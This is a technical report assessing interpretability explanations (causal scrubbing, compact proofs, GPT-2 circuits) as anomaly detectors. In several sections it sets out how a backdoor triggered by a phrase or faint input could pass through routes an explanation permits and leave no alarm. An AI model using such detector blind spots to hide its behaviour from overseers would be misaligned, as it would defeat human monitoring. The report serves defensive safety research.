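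The researchers found two such heads in the second layer by looking at where each head attended. They measured the loss only after tokens that tend to make induction useful. There, the full model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the two heads on a different, random text. The task was to explain this difference of 0.053.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions whose keys match. In the standard account of induction, the query and the value come directly from the tokens. The key comes from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, so the key at "ley" contains the information that "urs" came just before it.

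Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered only 35%. The researchers then tried five revisions:

| Explanation | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Average attention added | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
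| Last three tokens added | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| Three of those heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |
| Exceptions added | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 |

(The losses in the last column follow from the percentages and the rounded figures above.)

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to rely on this. Allowing for the average effect gave the biggest gain, 27 points. The next revision added 14 points by letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens instead of one or two, since an induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match.

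Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which an average over many texts represents badly. So the researchers let three of these heads and the previous-token head run on the real text without any swaps. This recovered 91% of the loss, but they thought the explanation specified too little. They then treated the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, swapped out the rest, and resumed scrubbing the previous-token head's attention. The score fell to 86%. Adding a list of situations in which the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after a quotation mark or after "a" or "an", raised it to 89%.

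The remaining 11% is a loss of about 0.006. Some of it comes from the list of exceptions, which groups cases where the head does different things. The three simplified heads also do more than the explanation includes. For example, one attends from "GOP" to earlier occurrences of "Democratic" and "Party". When the researchers measured the loss on all tokens instead of the selected ones, the recovered fraction was lower.

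### The same explanations as detectors

The researchers only used these explanations to account for the loss. As detectors, they would differ in ways that the recovered fraction doesn't capture.

A detector built on the standard account would be very noisy. On normal text, the account fails to recover about two-thirds of what the two heads contribute, so an anomaly would have to stand out against large residuals. Adding the average attention to the account would reduce the noise with little downside. An anomaly that changed where the first-layer heads attend would still leave a residual, because the scrubbed model takes its attention patterns from another text.

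Allowing the last three tokens is riskier. The detector would no longer flag an induction head for matching two tokens in a row, which is normal behavior. But a backdoor triggered by a particular three-token phrase could run entirely through permitted routes and leave no residual.

The version with four heads left intact has the highest score of the six and would probably raise the fewest false alarms. But it treats as normal anything those four heads pass to the induction heads' queries and keys, including the link between "GOP" and "Democratic" and any hidden rule an attacker put there. Simplifying three of the heads lowers the score by 5 points but lets the detector again flag their unexpected effects on the query. The list of exceptions then removes some false alarms with little loss of detection, since the previous-token head must still take its attention pattern from another text. The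 89% explanation is therefore probably better for catching anomalies than the 91% one.

None of the six would detect an anomaly in the other second-layer heads, which run on the real text throughout. The study explains only the contribution of two heads.

### The explanation that can never fail

The extreme case is the explanation "the whole network matters". Under this explanation every detail of the input counts, so the test can't swap one input for another. In the induction study, the two heads would get the same text as the rest of the model, which reproduces the original loss exactly, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

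This explanation is useless as a detector because its residual is zero on every input, including anomalies. It never raises an alarm, and its AUROC is 0.5 because all inputs tie. A comment under the Redwood Research post calls it the null hypothesis, the position of someone who knows nothing about the model. It would meet the vault rule's requirement of accounting for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, but it has only one part, so the operator couldn't leave tampering out of it.

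The formula for loss recovered doesn't penalise vagueness. Leaving four heads intact brought the explanation closer to the whole-network explanation, and it raised the score because the test could swap less. To judge an explanation as a detector, an operator also needs to know how much the test could swap.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can approve explanations that are false or incomplete. It describes two cases in which the explanation isn't specific enough because it leaves out a correlation that affects the model's performance. The resulting errors can cancel each other out.

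The recovered fraction can be misleadingly high when an explanation leaves out a circuit that suppresses a behaviour. A model may rely on a rule of thumb that usually works, along with another circuit that suppresses the rule when it doesn't. Where the rule works, the suppressing circuit only raises the loss, so an explanation that ignores this circuit gives the scrubbed model a lower loss than the real one. That can offset a higher loss elsewhere. Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that the real loss is 0.160 on every token, while the scrubbed loss is 0.120 on half of them and 0.200 on the other half. The average scrubbed loss is 0.160, so the recovered fraction is 100%, though the explanation gets the loss wrong on every token. An operator can detect this by comparing the two losses token by token.

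Noise can also partly cancel. If two components add the same random error to the output, their combined error has four times the variance of either error alone. When the test takes their activations from two different inputs, the errors become independent and the combined variance is only twice as large. If the noise harms the model, the scrubbed version therefore performs better than it should.

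Causal scrubbing also can't tell which of two features a component detects if they always occur together in the dataset. In the vault's training data, the diamond is present whenever the cameras show it. An explanation that a component tracks the diamond would pass the test just as well if the component tracked the camera image, and the difference would matter only once somebody tampered with the cameras.

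The test also needs other inputs to swap in. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a certain first name at three exact positions and a certain surname at three others. There is probably only one such text on the web. Unfamiliar inputs are more likely to lack a match, and they are the ones a monitor most needs to check. If the operator lets a new input be swapped with itself, the swap changes nothing and the residual shrinks.

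The post suggests letting an adversary add whichever details change an explanation's score most, to expose anything important the explanation leaves out. The algorithm can also be slow. Commenters pointed out that it visits each component once for every path from that component to the output, and one of the researchers confirmed that in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

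In a later comment, another of the researchers wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. The explanations they had tested scored much lower, and he couldn't tell whether they were good enough to use in AI safety or "so wrong as to be basically useless". He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as telling apart the different mechanisms a model uses, as an anomaly detector must.

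The results led Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months after the post. The researcher who reported this also doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. Another commenter was less pessimistic about toy models because they had found that the published explanation of small networks trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) held up quite well.

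### Proofs that assume the worst

Causal scrubbing fills the gaps in an explanation with random activations. A stricter approach fills them with the worst possible values and checks what still holds. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy.

The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the one just below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies the number it attends to. Other parts of the network contribute almost nothing.

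There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, so a computer can check every one. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the model and becomes impossible for bigger models. A shorter proof uses the explanation to avoid most of the checking. It handles the unexplained parts with pessimal ablation, which sets them to whatever values would hurt the model most and counts an answer as correct only if the model still gets it right.

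| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simpler sequences only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers also treated alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of the bounding tricks | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention averages its inputs. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the sequences built from them. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 points. The third proof also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike, and takes the worst case for some parts of the network separately instead of checking them in combination. This cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25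 points. A variant that replaces the table of attention strengths with an approximation based only on the size of each number guarantees slightly lower accuracy, 67.5%. In all, Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs that used the approximation to the attention table, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that the approximation fitted better.

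The trick in the last row reduces the looseness that comes from taking the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose one part adds y to the score of the right answer and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their effects cancel, but a proof that treats them separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, so it can only guarantee that the score drops by at most 10. The trick is to combine the terms that depend on y before taking the minimum, which requires knowing that both parts depend on it.

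Without that kind of knowledge, the bounds on small errors add up. The attention table comes from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors in a network don't add up. They propose settling for what typically happens instead of the worst case, as ARC's heuristic arguments do.

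An operator could raise an alarm whenever a proof fails to guarantee the model's answer. Given the gap between guaranteed and real accuracy, the second proof would raise false alarms on about 5% of normal inputs and the third on about 30%. If an input passes, the parts of the network that the proof accounts for are enough to produce the right answer, whatever the rest does. Like the partial explanation of the three-number program, such a detector errs towards false alarms. It also needs a precise definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most of what a language model does.

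### Guarantees since 2024

Other work has adopted the worst-case approach, but has not applied it to whole language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced them. Sharkey and colleagues note that even the proof for a toy model was completed "with great difficulty", and they consider formal verification of large, general systems well beyond what interpretability can currently support.

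Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify circuits in small vision models. They run the full network and the circuit on the same input, and use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a region around chosen examples. A second kind of guarantee requires the circuit to match the network for every activation that the ablated parts could take over such a region, so it does not depend on choosing one substitute value. In their experiments, circuits found by the usual sampling methods stopped being faithful after even tiny changes to the input.

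With such a certificate, an operator can set the alarm threshold at the tolerance and get no false alarms inside the region, but no anomaly inside the region can raise an alarm either. If a backdoor trigger is too faint to see, the triggered image may lie within the region. The certified circuit must then include the components that respond to the trigger in order to match the network, so the backdoor becomes part of the explanation. The region therefore needs to be as clean as the trusted set.

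Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can contain unnecessary parts even if removing any single one breaks it. In their example, two components always cancel each other, so removing one ruins the output but removing both changes nothing. A detector that keeps the pair in its circuit would accept anything else that passed through them.

For language models, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) certifies one layer at a time. It studies replacement networks, which stand in for part of a model and represent its activity as a short list of readable features. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it compares the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. The overlap (shared features divided by all features on either list) fell to 0.27 in the worst layer for one type of replacement network and 0.70 for another. A detector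 that used those features to define normal processing could flag a harmless synonym as an anomaly.

Retraining the replacement network for one layer of GPT-2 to make it easier to verify reduced the certified gap between it and the model by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive a change of wording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym.

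## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: an average that hides differences between inputs

GPT-2 also contains one of the most studied circuits in any language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the smallest GPT-2 model finishes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives this answer: find all the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects.

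A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The researchers subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

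### Twenty-six heads for one name

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the circuit contains 26 of them. They fall into seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same job using the information stored at "went" |
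| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, "to", pick up this record and steer the name mover heads away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name mover heads are missing |

The researchers found the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. They suspect that this backup behavior comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for working without them.

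To test the whole circuit, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. The circuit alone produced an average logit difference of 3.10, 87% of the full model's. Like the fraction of loss recovered, this is a single figure for all the prompts.

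The test left the MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, running on the real prompt. A hidden rule triggered by an early word could affect the predicted next word only through an attention head. But a rule triggered by the last word could work through the MLPs alone, and a detector built on this circuit would miss it.

### Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model

A circuit can match the model's average performance and still omit part of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. A researcher who found only one of them would measure perfect faithfulness. The omission would show up only when the researcher ablated the known circuit and the model still answered correctly.

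Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a completeness test. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two logit differences. If the circuit is complete, these stay close whichever heads are removed. There are too many sets to test them all, so they tried random sets and whole classes of heads, which produced only small gaps. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing whichever head widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

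"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both the simpler circuit and the model was enough to show that the circuit was incomplete, so choosing by the average alone would have favored the circuit that explains less.

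It is less clear whether a detector's circuit should include the backup heads, which do not normally copy the name to the output. If an unusual prompt disabled the name mover heads and the backup heads supplied the answer instead, the model would be using a mechanism not at work on trusted prompts. A circuit that includes the backup heads would reproduce the answer and leave no residual, so the detector would miss the change. With a circuit that omits them, the detector would raise an alarm. Including the backup heads describes more completely what the model can do, but explains less tightly what it normally does.

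### The prompts that fit worst

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers on each prompt. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The average itself also depends on how it is calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before calculating a percentage, but calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

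Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit can have a good average because prompts far above 100% offset prompts below 0%. They argue that a good circuit should also have low variance, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks directly for the worst case, where the circuit and the model disagree most. It measures disagreement by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token and is zero when they are identical. The researchers tested all million combinations of 1,000 prompts and 1,000 substitute sentences, which supply the activations for the ablated parts, and examined the largest disagreements.

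They tested the indirect-object circuit and two other published circuits. One, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The other, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The figures below come from a version of the test that matches each prompt with a similar substitute sentence, as the original studies of these circuits did. For the indirect-object task, the two sentences have the same place and object.

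| Circuit | Median KL divergence | Mean | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.11 | 1.38 | 0.93 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The worst result for the indirect-object circuit is 15 standard deviations above the mean. The prompts that the circuit gets badly wrong are ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", by a wide margin. In all ten bad cases that the researchers list, the circuit makes this mistake, naming the person who gives the necklace, kiss, ring or basketball as the one who receives it.

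Many of the worst prompts involve romantic objects, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The circuit does especially badly on prompts with "kiss" and "necklace", which partly supports this. But four of the ten worst prompts in the unmatched test involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. The dataset contains only eight objects, and the researchers think the circuit could do very poorly on others.

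The later-year circuit has no comparable failures. Even in its ten worst cases in the unmatched test, its top answer matched the model's. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst cases in that test used the same substitute sentence, so part of the spread came from the substitutes. An operator could reduce that part by averaging the residual over many substitutes, but the differences between prompts would remain.

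### Large percentages and large errors

The outliers of tens of thousands of percent look more alarming than they are. If the model's logit difference on some prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the circuit recovers 10,100% of it. If the model's is 3.56 and the circuit's is 2.56, the circuit recovers 72%. The circuit is off by exactly 1 both times. (These prompts are made up for illustration.)

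Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that this kind of division explains most of the extreme scores. They studied tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where a model must follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb. The scores varied enormously even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections was off by 27% of the model's effect, and a larger circuit was off by about 80 times the effect. The worst scores came from prompts on which the model's own effect was close to zero. The difference between circuit and model, without the division, tended to be largest where the model's effect was large.

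Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is "largely benign". This is good advice about which residual a detector should use, because a ratio would raise an alarm whenever the model was nearly undecided between two answers, which also happens on harmless inputs. It is less reassuring about the circuits, because the KL divergence does not involve dividing by the model's effect, and the indirect-object circuit still confidently gave the wrong name on some ordinary prompts.

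Benchmarks mostly don't measure this spread. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives each method one score per model and task. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and a perfect 1, across circuits containing from 0.1% to all of the model's connections. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best method scores 0.02 and random circuits score 0.75. The hidden test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which helps catch circuits that fit only the original prompts.

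However, most of that score comes from very large circuits, which are easy to make faithful. Under the benchmark's formula, a method would score about 0.014 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the connections and everything with 2% or more. A method can therefore get an excellent score even if its small circuits are poor, and the score doesn't measure how many prompts fit badly.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective. This improves the score but may not help a detector, because a component that matters on only a few normal prompts is unstable in this sense, and removing it would give those prompts larger residuals.

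### Several mechanisms in one circuit

A single circuit may fit some prompts badly because the model handles them differently. Wu and colleagues built a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small and compared the circuits. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits were similar within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task.

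High faithfulness doesn't rule out hidden differences between inputs. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms. In one experiment, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to add numbers and to remember which object was in which box. They built one circuit from the addition prompts, one from the box prompts and one from an equal mixture, each containing 5% of the model's connections.

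| Circuit built from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the first two circuits explains the other's task, but the third explains both tasks about as well as the specialised circuits do. Nothing in its scores suggests that it contains two mechanisms. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. The other 2% are in neither.

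The mixed circuit would be too permissive as a detector. If a backdoor made the model answer an addition prompt by looking up an object in a box, the addition circuit would probably leave a large residual. The mixed circuit contains most of the look-up route, so it could reproduce the answer and leave a small residual. A researcher who widens a circuit until it fits every trusted prompt therefore risks missing anomalies that use a normal mechanism on the wrong kind of prompt.

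Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their method scores how much each connection contributes on each prompt, then groups prompts with similar scores. The method produced seven groups on a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, one of them the indirect-object task, and no group contained prompts from both tasks. Within a single task, it worked best where the mechanisms differed most. Where the differences were subtler, its groups were not consistently better than random ones.

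The researchers leave open how to assign a new input to a group, which a detector has to do. If the operator picks the circuit that fits the new input best, an anomaly passes whenever any of the circuits explains it, which is the same problem as with the mixed circuit. The operator therefore has to choose the group without relying on fit.

*FACADE* (Pai, Carranza and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a detector that uses many circuits. It would group a network's activations, find the circuits responsible for each group, and treat inputs whose circuits are statistical outliers as anomalies. The method needs enough training examples to describe normal operation, and the paper reports no experiments.

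### Why the spread matters more than the average

An operator could use the indirect-object circuit as an alarm by taking the model's logit difference minus the circuit's as the residual. On normal prompts, this residual averages 0.46. Like the slight shortfall on every token in the earlier example, this average causes no false alarms by itself, because an operator who sets the threshold using trusted prompts will set it 0.46 higher.

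The spread doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose the residuals of normal prompts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. To flag 1% of them, the threshold has to be 2.33s above their average. Suppose also that an anomaly adds 0.5 to the residual. The detection rate is then

detection rate = Φ(0.5 ÷ s − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a spread of 0.1, the number in brackets is 2.67 and the detector catches 99.6% of anomalies. With a spread of 0.3, it is −0.66 and the detector catches only 25%. (The formula, and the figures below, are original working.)

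| Spread of normal residuals | Threshold above the average | Detection rate | AUROC | False-alarm rate if normal residuals rise by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 57% | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 25% | 0.88 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 9% | 0.76 | 3% |

The average can therefore rank two circuits in the wrong order for anomaly detection. One circuit might fall short of the model's logit difference by 0.46 on average, with a spread of 0.1, while another has no average shortfall but a spread of 0.3. The first recovers 87% of the logit difference on average and the second 100%, but the first would catch nearly every anomaly and the second would miss three in four.

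Once the operator has set the threshold properly, an incomplete circuit leads to missed anomalies, not extra false alarms. By contrast, the partial explanation of the three-number program caught every anomaly but raised false alarms. Its residual was always 0 or 1, so no threshold could separate a badly explained normal case from an anomaly. An operator who insisted on a 1% false-alarm rate would have had to stop flagging unexplained cases, and so would have missed every anomaly.

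Real residuals have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. For the indirect-object circuit in the matched test, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 99th percentile of the KL divergence at 1.82, but the measured value is 2.49. An operator who set the alarm threshold at 1.82 would get a false-alarm rate between 1% and 5%. With the threshold at 2.49, an anomaly has to add about 2.1 to the KL divergence of a typical prompt to raise an alarm. For the later-year circuit, adding 0.26 would be enough.

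The operator also needs enough trusted prompts to set the threshold. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a formula for worst-case testing that gives the number needed. With 1,049 independent prompts, an operator who sets the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the sample can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%. To be 99.9% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, the operator needs about 31,000 prompts.

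That confidence applies only while new prompts come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If normal residuals rise by 0.2 and the threshold stays the same, the false-alarm rate for the circuit with the smallest spread rises from 1% to 37% (last column of the table above), because its threshold is only 0.23 above the old average. The circuits with a larger spread raise fewer false alarms only because their thresholds are higher, which also makes them miss more anomalies.

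The indirect-object results suggest how easily this could happen. With matched substitute sentences, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.49. When the researchers let the substitute sentence mention a different place and object, more than three-quarters of the KL divergences were above 4, although the prompts were the same kind of harmless sentence. A change in the prompts could have a similar but smaller effect. If the trusted set contained no sentences about kisses or necklaces, the operator would set the threshold too low, and some ordinary sentences about kisses or necklaces would raise alarms.

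## The same circuit on altered prompts: explanations that fit too much

Altered prompts can also cause the opposite problem, where a circuit still gives the right answer even though the algorithm researchers attribute to it cannot work. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in the indirect-object circuit (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

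The published algorithm discards the repeated name, so Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts that defeat it by repeating both names. Their DoubleIO variant (IO stands for indirect object) inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names appear twice, so discarding the repeated names leaves no answer. TripleIO also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. A circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should wrongly answer "John".

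They ran 200 prompts of each kind through GPT-2 small and through the published circuit. The table shows the average logit differences, and the residual is the model's average minus the circuit's.

| Prompt | Model | Published circuit | Residual | Circuit with added connections | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.37 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | −0.60 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
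| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | −1.95 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens as the names repeat, but the circuit's barely changes. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the model's, and the circuit answers almost every prompt correctly.

The ablation causes this. The published circuit uses its duplicate token heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts. The test replaces whatever those heads would pass on from the second "Mary" with an average. "John" is then the only repeated name the later heads can detect, so they steer the name mover heads away from it. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject,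 and stress that it is a by-product of the test, not how the model solves the task.

Repeating the original search on the new prompts turned up the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 connections from the second "Mary" for DoubleIO and 20 from the later mentions of "Mary" for TripleIO. The added connections make the model less accurate because they lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well. The order of the names also matters, though it isn't part of the published algorithm. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

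### An anomaly with a normal residual

The altered prompts are harmless but make a useful test. If the trusted set contains only original prompts, a detector should flag the altered ones, because the model reaches "Mary" on them in a way that the published explanation rules out.

Whether the residual raises an alarm depends on how the operator uses it. An alarm that goes off only when the model outdoes the circuit will miss these prompts, because here the circuit outdoes the model. An operator who flags large differences in either direction has a better chance. DoubleIO moves the average residual by 0.97 and TripleIO by 2.31. Suppose residuals on normal prompts follow a bell curve and the operator flags the 1% farthest from the average. The thresholds below were calculated for this report. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 0.77 on either side, so a typical prompt of either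 kind raises an alarm. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only TripleIO does, and with 1, neither does. The real standard deviation may well be large. The widest variation that Miller and colleagues measured between prompts is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.3 on a logit difference of 3.5.

The last two columns of the table are more worrying because, with the added connections, the circuit's residuals are 0.50 and 0.25, close to the normal 0.37. An explanation that specifies only that these 26 heads produce the answer permits those connections, so a detector based on it would probably not raise an alarm. The list of heads is the same for the original and altered prompts, although the heads handle two repeated names instead of one on the altered prompts.

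### Components, connections and roles

An explanation can claim more or less about a circuit. A component list identifies the heads and layers that matter. A connection list also includes which of them pass information to which others, and from which words. A role description adds what each component computes. Causal scrubbing tests role descriptions, while path patching, a simpler method, tests only whether a route matters, as Miller and colleagues explain.

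The three-number program shows how much the difference can matter. Its components are two maxima and a comparison, and every accepted triple uses all of them, connected in the same way. A list of components or connections would therefore include the whole program, leave a residual of zero on every triple, and catch none of the 45 anomalies. A role description would add that the first maximum passes on b. An operator can test this by replacing the first maximum with b. Nothing changes for (3, 7, 5), but for (9, 4, 9) the program now compares 4 with 9 and rejects. This test catches all 45 anomalies with no false alarms.

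| Explanation | Could notice | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | An answer that depends on a head outside the circuit | Any new use of the heads inside it |
| Connection list | Also a listed head taking information from a new place, as on DoubleIO | A different signal along a listed connection |
| Role description | Also a familiar route carrying different information | Anything that fits a role described too broadly |

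In real models, a circuit defined by its components allows far more computation than one defined by its connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits in Pythia, a family of public language models, on a task that involves copying a repeated sequence. The first test kept only the connections that the search had selected. The second kept every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of what a list of components appears to explain can therefore come from connections that nobody has identified, and an anomaly could use any of them.

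*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that component-level circuits for different tasks overlap heavily because they consist largely of the same MLP blocks. If a backdoor made the model switch to another task, much of the new computation might stay inside the old circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next, so using them as detectors would probably produce many false alarms.

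A connection list can also be too permissive. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals that each attention head in GPT-2 receives on indirect-object prompts. One name mover head receives markedly different signals depending on which of the two people the prompt names first, even though the same word carries the signals in both cases. Neither a component list nor a connection list would show the difference. A detailed role description would, but both orders are normal, so a detector whose trusted set contained only one order could flag every prompt with the other.

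### What the ablation leaves in

S2 hacking comes from one choice of ablation, and other choices give the same circuit very different scores. The circuit's published score of 87% comes from replacing whole heads with their average activations, except at the words where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues varied each part of this procedure. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered it, and so did ignoring word positions. Some versions gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely. The original claim specified both connections and positions, and in the version closest to it, the median prompt scored well over 100%.

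*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three kinds of substitute. Its faithfulness scale runs from 0 for the fully ablated model to 1 for the intact one, so the figures aren't directly comparable to the 87%. The paper also reports how often the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

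| Substitute activations | Faithfulness | Same name when the model is right | Same name when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| From another sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Learned to match the model | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With the average as the substitute, the circuit reproduces nearly all of the model's right answers but fewer than one in six of its mistakes, so it behaves more like a separate method for solving the task than a copy of the model. An alarm that compared only the circuit's final answers with the model's would therefore mostly flag wrong names and pass right ones, however the model reached them.

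Researchers can find parts of the model outside the published circuit that cause many of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and word position to the circuit and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of these mistakes, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model's right answers fell by only 0.41 points.

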